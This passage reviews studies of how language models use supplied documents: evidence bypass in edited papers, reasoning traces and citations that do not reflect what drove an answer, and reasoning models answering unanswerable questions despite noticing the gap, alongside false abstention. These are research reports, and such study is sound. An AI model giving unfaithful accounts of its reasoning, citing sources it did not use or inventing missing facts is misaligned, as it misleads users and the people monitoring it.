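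The team also had a language model compare the concepts in five models' traces with the students' lists. The traces contained about 28% of the needed concepts whether the models had no documents, only relevant ones, or relevant ones mixed with distractors. The share was 69% when the prompt included the list of concepts. The documents therefore hardly changed which concepts the models reasoned with, even though the relevant ones raised these models' accuracy from 55.2% to 61.7%. This suggests that the reasoning was only weakly grounded in the documents, but the finding depends on one model's judgement of which concepts match.

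These results don't show whether reasoning helps, because the team didn't test any of the 14 models both with and without it. Most of the models ran in a reasoning mode or at high effort.

### R1 and V3 with true, false and irrelevant passages

Replacing a true passage with a false one is closer to the chemist's edit. Marjanović and colleagues did this with R1 and V3 on 100 general-knowledge questions from Natural Questions. For each question, GPT-4o-mini wrote a false passage, a matching false answer and an irrelevant passage.

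| Passage | What the score counts | R1 | V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Responses containing the correct answer | 70% | 69% |
| False | Responses containing the false answer | 78% | 78% |
| Irrelevant | Responses that decline to answer | 94% | 93% |

The two models never differ by more than one question. R1's training in long reasoning does not seem to have made it follow supplied text any more or less, although a test this small could miss a difference of several points. Both models reproduced false answers more often than correct ones, probably because GPT-4o-mini had built each false passage around the false answer. The measure also overcounts, since it includes responses that mention the false answer only to reject it.

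In one example, the false passage states that the Arctic Circle crosses Norway at Oslo. R1's trace places Oslo near 60° north and the Arctic Circle near 66°, and it flags a possible error in the passage. R1 then answers "Oslo" because the question is based on the passage. The trace would alert a reader to a problem that the answer alone would hide, and an accuracy score doesn't measure this benefit of reasoning.

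R1 wrote an average of about 200 tokens when given a correct passage, 219 when given a false one and 1,311 when given an irrelevant one. A passage that contradicted its memory made its reasoning only slightly longer, but a passage with no answer in it led to a long search for one.

The team also altered examples instead of facts. R1 had to label short texts as positive or negative after seeing 32 labelled examples, and the team varied how many of those labels were wrong. Measured against the true labels, R1's accuracy was 98% when all the examples were right, 74% when half were wrong and 6% when all were wrong, because it had learned to reverse the labels. Its reasoning traces were longest, at 2,412 tokens, when three quarters of the examples were wrong. In one of these traces, R1 settled on a rule based on how often the letter "e" appeared.

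R1 did beat V3 on CHASE-QA, a set of 671 questions that require information from several long documents. R1 scored 45.2% and V3 33.8%, while the standard model Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 63.2%. R1 therefore outscored V3 when the models had to combine documents, as it had on SciCUEval, but not when they had to choose between a passage and their memory.

### The same models with reasoning on and off

Comparing the same model with reasoning on and off is more informative than comparing R1 with V3. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) makes this comparison for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and also tests R1, V3, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick. The 200 questions ask for simple facts, such as who directed a film, and half are about famous subjects and half about obscure ones. Each question comes with a false claim, for example that a source names a different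 director.

Depending on the instruction, the models had to answer only from the document, reconsider an earlier answer after the user reported a source that contradicted it, or answer from their own knowledge while seeing a document that might contain errors.

When told to use only the document, the models adopted its claim 95% to 99% of the time, so reasoning could hardly raise the rate. Across all three instructions, Claude adopted the false claim 262 times with reasoning on and 284 times with it off, out of roughly 600 responses in each setting. Gemini adopted it 298 times with reasoning on and 286 times with it off. These differences are small and go in opposite directions, so they are not evidence that a reasoning mode makes models follow documents more closely.

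However, the "off" setting again included written reasoning, because the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning in the visible answer in every setting. The comparison therefore measures only what a separate trace adds to that visible reasoning.

Jeripity Venkata also examined 71 cases in which a model accepted a false claim under one instruction and rejected it under another. The visible reasoning was very similar in both. On a scale where identical texts score 1, pairs of responses with opposite answers averaged 0.784, pairs with the same answer 0.817, and pairs about unrelated questions 0.140. When Claude had to give the occupation of Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese astronomer whom the document called a politician, it listed the same three facts about his life in both responses but accepted the document's claim in only one.

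Jeripity Venkata concludes that people who monitor models should watch the models' expressions of confidence rather than their arguments. The measurement doesn't fully support this, because Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge" before comparing the texts, and those phrases are the most likely to give the reason for the choice. The remaining text is mostly biography, which should be similar whichever choice the model makes. The result does show that a model can list accurate facts about a subject and still either accept or reject a false claim.

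The separate traces for opposite answers were somewhat less similar to each other than the visible reasoning was (average similarity of 0.709, compared with 0.787). But this comparison covers only 23 cases, and the difference came mainly from Gemini and did not appear in Claude.

Whether a model follows a document also depends on the claim and the task. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) identified questions that each model answered consistently. They then gave the model passages that supported its answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. One absurd passage attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a dance party.

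When GPT-5.2 had to rely only on the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with supporting ones, even though the models wrote an explanation before choosing an answer. Conflict made little difference when the task was just to copy a sentence. Models also had trouble ignoring a passage. When GPT-5.2 had to rely only on its own knowledge, a plausible contradiction lowered its accuracy from 89.2% to 33.7%, and an absurd one to 71.8%.

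*The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) also examines the effect of difficulty. It compares answers to the same questions on original databases and on copies with changed values. Models usually followed a changed value when they only had to read one cell. As the questions required more steps, the models relied more often on familiar facts, and many of their explanations cited real-world knowledge instead of the table. Stronger models did better on long questions, but their accuracy still dropped when the values changed.

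Reasoning produced some of its largest gains on multi-source questions in SciCUEval and SciTrek, but the many steps in these questions also give a model more chances to replace a supplied value with a remembered one.

### Evidence bypass in scientific papers

The tests described so far concern films, geography and other general knowledge. A scientific paper is longer, its results need interpretation, and a model often has no firm prior answer to questions about its details. In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) edited papers from QASPER, a set of questions about research papers on language processing, and PeerQA, whose questions come from peer reviews.

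For each question, the researchers changed one decisive fact in the paper and every mention that depended on it. An edit might change an improvement of 4.2 points to 2.4, replace method A with method B, or change "improves" to "degrades". For control versions, they either reworded the decisive passage without changing its meaning or inserted irrelevant paragraphs from another paper.

The team was studying a training method called on-policy distillation. A small student model, Qwen3-4B, wrote its own responses, and a larger teacher model, Qwen3-30B, supplied probabilities for every next token. Training moved the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. For comparison, the team trained other copies of the student on correct answers alone or on the teacher's reasoning traces that had led to correct answers.

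The main measure is evidence bypass:

bypass = P(answer on edited paper = old answer | answer on original paper was correct)

In the chemist's example, it is the share of correct answers that stay at 1/8 after the edit. The results on QASPER are in per cent:

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Correct, original papers | Correct, edited papers | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 49.0 | 44.5 | 20.1 |
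| Trained on answers | 50.2 | 43.8 | 23.7 |
| Trained on reasoning traces | 51.4 | 42.3 | 29.6 |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4 | 39.2 | 35.8 |
| Distillation with paired papers | 51.9 | 42.7 | 25.9 |

Distillation raised accuracy by 3.4 points on the original papers but lowered it by 5.3 points on the edited ones, a difference of 8.7 points (95% interval 5.1 to 12.4). A test using only the original papers would have shown only the improvement.

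The two bypass rates refer to different sets of questions, because the distilled model answered more of the original questions correctly. This difference can explain less than half of the increase. Out of 1,000 questions, the untrained model would answer 490 correctly and keep the old answer to about 98 of them after the edit. The distilled model would answer 524 correctly and keep the old answer to about 188. Even if it kept its answer on all 34 additional questions, they would account for only 34 of the roughly 90 additional kept answers.

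The problem appeared only when the decisive facts changed, so the controls rule out a general sensitivity to edits. In the control with reworded papers, distillation raised accuracy from 48.7% to 51.9%, almost the same gain as with the originals.

Memory seems to be involved. The team measured how strongly the untrained model favoured the original answer when it wasn't given the paper, and divided the questions into four groups by the strength of that preference. Distillation raised bypass from 12% to 17% in the group with the weakest preference and from 29% to 49% in the group with the strongest.

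Xu and colleagues point out that ordinary training can't distinguish a model that reads the supplied paper from one that doesn't. If each question comes with only one paper, a model can fit the training examples just as well by learning to answer from the question alone. The test questions came from different papers, so the student can't have memorised their answers, but it may have learned to give the answer it first preferred.

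Their remedy is to train on each question with two papers that support different answers. A model that ignores the paper gives the same answer both times and can be right at most once. The team also adds a penalty for each paper:

penalty = max(0, m − s(supported answer) + s(other answer))

Here the score s is the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to an answer given that paper, and the margin m is 0.2. If the new answer scores −0.9 and the old answer scores −0.6 with the edited paper, the penalty is 0.2 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.5. The penalty is zero when the new answer scores at least 0.2 higher than the old one.

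Paired training recovered 66% of the accuracy that distillation had lost on edited papers and kept most of the gain on the originals, but bypass remained higher than before training. Showing the teacher the decisive passage worked better still. The student then reached 60.6% on the original papers and 52.6% on the edited ones, with bypass at only 14.8%. Learning from a teacher therefore does not have to weaken grounding, but this method requires someone to mark the decisive passage in advance.

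The comparison most relevant to reasoning modes is between training on answers and training on reasoning traces. The version trained on traces was 1.2 points better on the original papers but 1.5 points worse on the edited ones, and its bypass rate was 5.9 points higher. So learning to imitate correct reasoning did not teach this small model to follow the evidence. But every version wrote out its steps during the test, so these figures do not measure the effect of turning reasoning on.

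In earlier work on general knowledge, Jeripity Venkata found that models resist documents more when the fact in question is well known. The same seems to hold in science, since bypass in the QASPER experiment was highest where the model already favoured an answer. A chemist therefore has more reason to be careful when a new paper contradicts a textbook value than when it reports the half-life of a new mutant.

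How often models adopt a short false claim does not predict how accurately they answer questions about edited papers. Models told to use only the document adopted such a claim about 98% of the time, but the untrained Qwen3-4B correctly answered fewer than half of the questions on edited papers, where it also had to find and interpret the evidence. Claude and Gemini behaved similarly with reasoning on and off, but on questions that required almost no inference, so the same may not hold for edited papers. None of these studies tested a hybrid model on edited scientific papers in both modes.

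### Unsupported statements in reasoning traces

An answer can agree with the evidence even if the trace before it contains unsupported statements. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured this in small reasoning models answering questions about news articles. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checked each sentence of the traces against the article. The table shows percentages.

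| Model | Answer supported | Every sentence of the trace supported | Every key sentence supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B trained on R1's responses | 67.4 | 6.0 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 92.0 | 28.4 | 52.9 |

The figures for whole traces overstate the problem, because a single unsupported sentence makes a trace fail. If each sentence had a 95% chance of passing, a trace of 50 sentences would pass only 8% of the time. Some of the failed sentences were also irrelevant to the answer. The last column is more informative because it covers only the sentences that mattered most for the answer. About half or more of the traces still had an unsupported statement among those sentences.

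Faulty statements in a reasoning trace can cause errors on other questions. Nie and colleagues took correct answers whose traces contained such statements and had GPT-5.2 write new questions about those statements. The two models gave unsupported answers to 59% and 49% of the new questions. These rates are inflated because GPT-5.2 wrote five questions for each case and the team kept the one with the most errors.

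Rewarding only correct answers made the traces less faithful to the articles. The team then rewarded or penalised individual sentences of the trace as well. This training raised the smaller model's average F1 score across five sets of general questions from 44.9 to 62.3, and its average share of supported answers from 66.2% to 79.8%.

Search agents show a similar gap between answers and reasoning. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) had a language model judge whether an agent's reasoning after each search was consistent with the retrieved text and used it. On HotpotQA, the Search-R1 agent's reasoning passed 56.4% of the time, and the best agent they tested, ReSearch, reached 58.6%.

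Accuracy was a poor predictor of this measure. On Natural Questions, Search-R1 answered 48.0% of the questions correctly and another agent, DeSA-7B, answered 46.8%, but Search-R1's reasoning passed 68.5% of the time and DeSA-7B's passed 25.5%. A low score doesn't always mean that an agent ignored the text, because the judge might also fail an agent that answers without discussing what it has read, as the agents in *PaperSearchQA* often did.

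All these measurements depend on automatic judges, which make many mistakes. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested existing methods of detecting unsupported statements in summaries against human judgements. None reached an average balanced accuracy of 78%, where guessing gives 50%.

The errors may be worse for new science. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4o, acting as a judge, sometimes marked an answer wrong because it contradicted GPT-4o's knowledge, even though the answer matched the passage. Such a judge could reject an accurate statement about a surprising new result. For scientific traces, the general figures are therefore a reason to check individual statements against the paper, but they don't estimate how many will be wrong.

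### Whether a cited source was used

As the orvase example showed, a model can cite a table for a number it took from memory. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls such a citation correct if the table supports the number, but not faithful, because the model did not use the table to produce it. The text would be the same either way, so readers can't tell from it whether the model used the table.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, estimate that about one citation in seven is unfaithful in this sense on questions based on Wikipedia. They compared a model with three search agents trained from it using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The agents produced unfaithful citations at about the same rate as the original model, and one was slightly worse. Legal questions are closer to expert work. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) reports that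 a model's legal reasoning can name a real authority and describe it accurately even when the verdict does not depend on it.

Deleting the cited passage can be a misleading test. If the chemist deletes the 40-minute entry and the model still answers 1/8, the model may have read the table the first time and relied on memory the second. Changing the entry to 24 minutes is more informative, because an answer of 1/32 would be very unlikely to come from memory.

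Reasoning models' responses mention more of what influences their answers than other models' responses do. In *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) added cues to MMLU questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. Among cases where the cue changed the model's answer, 59% of R1's responses described the professor's influence, compared with 7% for V3, a non-reasoning model, although both were prompted to think step by step.

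R1's trace mentioned the cue that had changed its answer 34% of the time when the cue was a long argument for one option, and 6% of the time when the researchers inserted an answer that the model had supposedly given earlier. When a user simply asked "Are you sure?", almost no model's trace mentioned that the question had changed its answer. These cues are artificial, and the percentages measure only how often a real influence appears in the trace. A chemist who reads "according to the table" in a trace needs to know how often such a stated influence is real.

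Xu and colleagues' experiment comes closest to this situation in science. Their prompt required the model to name the paragraphs of the paper that supported each step. Before distillation, the cited text adequately supported 69.8% of the claims relevant to the answer. Afterwards it adequately supported only 57.0%, even though more of the answers were correct. In a smaller sample that experts checked without knowing which version had written the claims, the error rate rose from 28.5% to 38.3%.

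## Tests with questions that have no supported answer

If the chemist deletes the 40-minute entry from her table, a model should say that the table does not give the half-life. Researchers test whether models do this by asking questions that leave out information needed to answer them. On many of these tests, reasoning models have done worse than the standard models developers trained them from.

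### Accuracy, precision and statistical recall

Accuracy on answerable questions does not measure whether a model abstains when it should, because a model that never abstains could still score 100%.

Suppose the chemist asks a hybrid model 200 questions about her tables, after deleting the necessary entry for half of them.

| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, correct answer | 70 | 80 |
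| Answerable, wrong answer | 20 | 17 |
| Answerable, declined | 10 | 3 |
| Unanswerable, declined | 60 | 40 |
| Unanswerable, answered anyway | 40 | 60 |

Reasoning raises accuracy on the answerable questions from 70% to 80%, but unsupported answers rise from 40 to 60. Two measures describe the abstentions:

precision = correct abstentions / all abstentions

statistical recall = correct abstentions / all unanswerable questions

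With reasoning on, precision rises from 60/70 (86%) to 40/43 (93%), while statistical recall falls from 60% to 40%. Precision alone would make the change look like an improvement. Statistical recall is the same as the rejection rate, so a model that declined every question would score 100% on recall but only 50% on precision.

Precision also depends on the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. If only 10 of 110 questions were unanswerable, the same model with reasoning off would correctly decline 6 of them and wrongly decline 10 answerable ones, for a precision of 38%. Some researchers therefore report the false abstention rate, the share of answerable questions that a model declines. In this example, that rate is 10% with reasoning off and 3% with it on, regardless of the mix.

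### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, combined 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Most are general questions with false premises, unknown answers or missing details. Four datasets are scientific or medical:

- ALCUNA asks about real and invented species, sometimes without the necessary data.
- MediQ contains medical questions, and the team removed the patient's details from one version of each.
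- QASPER includes questions that the supplied computer science paper does not answer.
- GPQA-Abstain consists of GPQA Diamond questions, with and without the text that comes before the final question. One shortened version asks only "What is its oscillation frequency?" and lists four formulas.

The team compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned standard models underlying them. The table gives averages over all the datasets, in per cent.

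| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Statistical recall of abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, standard | 78 | 66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B trained on R1's responses, reasoning | 81 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, standard | 75 | 71 |
| s1.1-32B, trained from Qwen2.5-32B, reasoning | 80 | 43 |

The share of unanswerable questions that received an answer rose from 34% to 54% for Llama and from 29% to 57% for Qwen. The average change is 24 percentage points, which the paper reports as a "24%" drop in abstention. Abstention also fell on the mathematics and science datasets, although R1's training had made Llama clearly more accurate on the answerable GPQA questions. Precision was close to 100% for most models on most datasets, so models rarely declined a question they should have answered.

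The set-up may have exaggerated the drop. The team capped each reasoning trace at 4,000 tokens and, for s1.1, added the words "Final Answer:", which encourage a definite answer. The team ran OpenAI's reasoning model o1 through its ordinary interface. It declined 66% of the unanswerable questions, close to GPT-4o's 69%, so reasoning models are not always much worse at abstaining. A small language model judged all the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

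Giving s1.1 more reasoning tokens raised its accuracy, while its abstention rate stayed level or fell. Abstention showed no clear trend for o1, which declined to answer 63% of the unanswerable GPQA questions at low reasoning effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high.

A later study, *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026), supports the main result with more models. It compared standard and reasoning versions from six families on questions from AbstentionBench and school mathematics problems with one value removed. The standard versions were better at abstaining than at answering. The reverse was true of the reasoning versions, even though their prompt warned that information might be missing and told them to abstain if it was.

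Kirichenko and colleagues, however, used a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's question) to tell models to reply "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient and to ask for clarification when a question was underspecified. With this prompt, both standard and reasoning models abstained more often, with no significant loss of precision.

Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, tested a much shorter prompt on Qwen3 with its reasoning mode on. The prompt told the model to answer if the given information was sufficient and otherwise to abstain. On 404 unanswerable questions, some of them from AbstentionBench, Qwen3-8B's abstention rate rose from 47.8% to 78.7%. Its accuracy on 340 answerable questions fell only from 92.1% to 90.0%. Much of the failure therefore occurs because models don't abstain unless prompted, not because they can't tell that something is missing.

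### Traces that notice the gap

One of Li and Gu's questions is how much John's six weeks of physical therapy cost at $125 an hour. Qwen3-4B writes in its trace that the number and length of the sessions are missing, so there is not enough information. It then writes that the problem "is likely expecting a numerical answer", assumes one hour a week and calculates $750. Its final response gives that figure, with a note about the assumption.

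To find out how common this is, Li and Gu used a language model to check whether each trace explicitly stated the problem, giving it the question and the trace but not the final answer. According to this check, Qwen3-4B's traces included such a statement in 316 of the 404 unanswerable cases. Qwen3-4B still gave an unsupported answer in 135 of those 316 (42.7%). It failed to abstain on about 214 questions in all, so about 63% of its failures followed a trace that stated the problem.

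Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, found the same pattern in five reasoning models. They tested the models on 1,000 competition mathematics problems that had been made unanswerable, for example by removing a condition. The prompt explicitly allowed "I don't know" as an answer. Sometimes the models invented the missing detail, and sometimes they kept returning to the same difficulty until they reached the 10,000-token limit.

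The team interrupted the failed traces at many points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases that had run out of tokens, the model could abstain correctly when interrupted. It could often also explain what was wrong with the question, but that result is weaker because the request for an explanation revealed that the question was unanswerable.

Liu and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The probes became better at separating answerable from unanswerable questions as the reasoning went on, and by the end their accuracy exceeded 80% for most models, compared with 50% for guessing. Longer reasoning therefore seems to make it easier to detect from the activations that information is missing, even when the model answers as if nothing were missing.

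The same gap exists before a model writes anything. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, studied impossible mathematics and programming questions, such as the value of cot(−540°), which is undefined. Across 11 models, a single direction in the internal activations distinguished impossible questions from answerable ones. In a random pair with one question of each kind, the impossible one scored higher along this direction about 94% of the time. Yet the models often answered anyway. Shifting the activations along this direction changed how often some models pointed out the problem, so the signal can influence the answer.

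Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked at how such a signal loses out. For ten instruction-tuned models, they calculated

Δ = (highest score of any token that begins an answer) − (highest score of any token that begins an abstention)

A positive Δ means the model is about to answer. On average, Δ was zero or higher for 27% of the unanswerable questions, and its sign matched the model's behaviour in 97.6% of all cases. Parts of the network that promote answering acted in earlier layers, while parts that promote abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the result.

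Neither study examined written reasoning traces, so they don't explain why reasoning training makes models worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the rewards are the cause. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, as in R1-Zero's training apart from the format reward, training would favour guessing, because a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average and "I don't know" earns 0.

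The evidence for this explanation is limited. Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, a series of models with public versions from each stage of training. The stage that rewarded checkable answers lowered average abstention by 1 point in the larger model and 2 points in the smaller one. That is far less than the 24-point drop, so other parts of reasoning training probably matter too.

### Rewarding models for stopping early

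Tsvilodub and colleagues found that reasoning models typically mentioned the missing information within the first quarter of the trace and then kept going. They designed a reward that penalises this:

r = 0.5 + 0.5a − 0.5 × (n − k) / n

Here a is 1 for a correct answer or a correct abstention and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the trace, and k is the number of the first sentence that mentions missing information. If a trace first mentions missing information in sentence 10 and abstains after sentence 40, the reward is 0.625. Abstaining after sentence 12 raises it to 0.917, and giving an unsupported answer after sentence 40 lowers it to 0.125. If no sentence mentions missing information, the penalty is zero.

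The team trained four models with 4 to 8 billion weights on a mix of about 60% unanswerable and 40% answerable questions. Abstention on unanswerable questions rose by an average of 17.5 points according to the results section, but by 14.7% according to the paper's summary. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points, and reasoning traces became 44% shorter.

The models also learned to abstain when training rewarded only correct answers and correct abstentions, so the penalty for continuing was probably not what taught them to do so. Accuracy fell by 2 points with this simpler reward. On most kinds of AbstentionBench question, the 4-billion-weight models declined to answer 69% of the unanswerable questions before training, 77% after training with the new reward and 85% after training with the simpler one. The new reward mainly saved tokens. On the same kinds of question, accuracy was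 72% with the new reward and 69% with the simpler one.

A model that gives fewer unsupported answers can also refuse more questions that it could have answered. After this training, a version of Qwen3-4B declined 18.4% of answerable questions in one test. In the same test, Tsvilodub and colleagues tried a method from Liu and colleagues, which uses a probe to stop the reasoning trace when a question looks unanswerable and then instructs the model to abstain. With this method, the model declined 33.3% of answerable questions, and abstention on the unanswerable ones did not improve. In Liu and colleagues' own tests, the method raised Qwen3-14B's abstention rate from 54% to 78%, while accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. The results may differ because Tsvilodub and colleagues had already instructed the model in the prompt to stop as soon as it found something missing.

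### Training on a single unanswerable question

Li and Gu trained Qwen3 on a single problem, in which the price of a call falls to $0.20 a minute after 16 minutes and the model must find the cost of 36 minutes without being given the initial price. The teacher, a frozen copy of the same model, received the two-sentence prompt about abstaining, and the student did not. At each of ten training steps, the student generated 32 responses, and training moved its probability for every token towards the teacher's. The aim was to make the model behave the same way without the prompt as it already did with it.

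The table shows percentages for the 340 answerable and 404 unanswerable questions.

| Model | Answerable, correct | Answerable, declined | Unanswerable, declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 90.6 | 0.0 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, with the prompt | 90.3 | 0.6 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on one example | 87.1 | 3.2 | 86.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 92.1 | 0.0 | 47.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, with the prompt | 90.0 | 0.0 | 78.7 |
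| Qwen3-8B, trained on one example | 89.1 | 2.6 | 85.9 |

When the researchers restored the initial price and trained on the resulting answerable problem, the benefit disappeared, so it depended on the missing information. Training without the price also made Qwen3-4B less likely to give an unsupported answer after its trace had identified a gap. It gave unsupported answers in 16 of 356 such cases (4.5%), down from 42.7% before training.

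Accuracy fell by 3.5 points for Qwen3-4B and 3.0 for Qwen3-8B. If a lost correct answer is as bad as an unsupported one, training Qwen3-4B on the example is better than just using the prompt only when more than about 22% of questions are unanswerable. For Qwen3-8B, the threshold is about 11%. More than half of the questions in Li and Gu's test were unanswerable, which favours a cautious model.

The effect of the training did extend to graduate-level science. On 40 unanswerable GPQA questions, abstention nearly tripled, to 72.5% for Qwen3-4B and 67.5% for Qwen3-8B. But Qwen3-4B's combined GPQA score of 58.8% implies that it answered only 18 of the 40 answerable questions correctly, or 45%, compared with the 55.9% the Qwen team measured on all of GPQA Diamond. The difference could be due to chance with so few questions, but Li and Gu also report that longer training on one example increased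 false abstention on hard GPQA questions, where a lack of knowledge can resemble a missing premise.

These GPQA questions are also a narrow test of scientific caution. A question about "its" oscillation frequency is visibly incomplete, but a chemist more often has a complete question and a paper that lacks the result needed to answer it. Evidence can also exist but be weak, as in MedEvidence's "uncertain effect" questions, which every model handled poorly. Tsvilodub and colleagues report no separate result for graduate-level science.

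### Why SciCUEval seems to disagree

On SciCUEval's absence questions, R1 abstained slightly more often than V3 (12% against 6%), and Qwen3-8B with reasoning on abstained 44% of the time, far more than most models. AbstentionBench, by contrast, found that reasoning training reduced abstention. Both tests report recall, the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines, so the conflict does not arise from one of them reporting precision instead.

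R1 and V3 most likely scored low on SciCUEval because its prompt discouraged declining to answer. AbstentionBench's judge, by contrast, counted caveats, requests for clarification and partial answers as abstentions. In Marjanović and colleagues' test with irrelevant passages, both R1 and V3 declined more than 90% of the time. The two models can therefore abstain almost always or almost never, depending on the test, and they differ little from each other in both cases.

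V3's score also had little room to fall, because the model declined only 6% of unanswerable questions. The models in AbstentionBench started between 66% and 71% and dropped 24 points.

On SciCUEval, a model has to establish that an entry is missing from a table with hundreds of others, and it can use a reasoning trace to check them. But in GPQA-Abstain, the details are missing from a short question, so the model has little to search, and a longer trace gives it more opportunity to invent them.

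Developers made each reasoning model in AbstentionBench's pairs by training the standard model further, whereas R1 and V3 differ in all their post-training. AbstentionBench's results are therefore better evidence of how this further training affects abstention.

Qwen3-8B's high rank on SciCUEval probably reflects its family more than its use of reasoning. Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B and a Llama model of the same size, trained on R1's responses, the same prompt and mathematics problems. Qwen3-8B abstained 47% of the time and the Llama model 17%, though both write long reasoning traces. Li and Gu found that Qwen3-8B abstained 48% of the time unprompted, close to its 44% on SciCUEval, so its SciCUEval rate was not unusually high for this model. It ranked high because most of the other models hardly abstained at all. None of these results compares Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on and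 off, so they can't show whether reasoning made it more or less likely to abstain.
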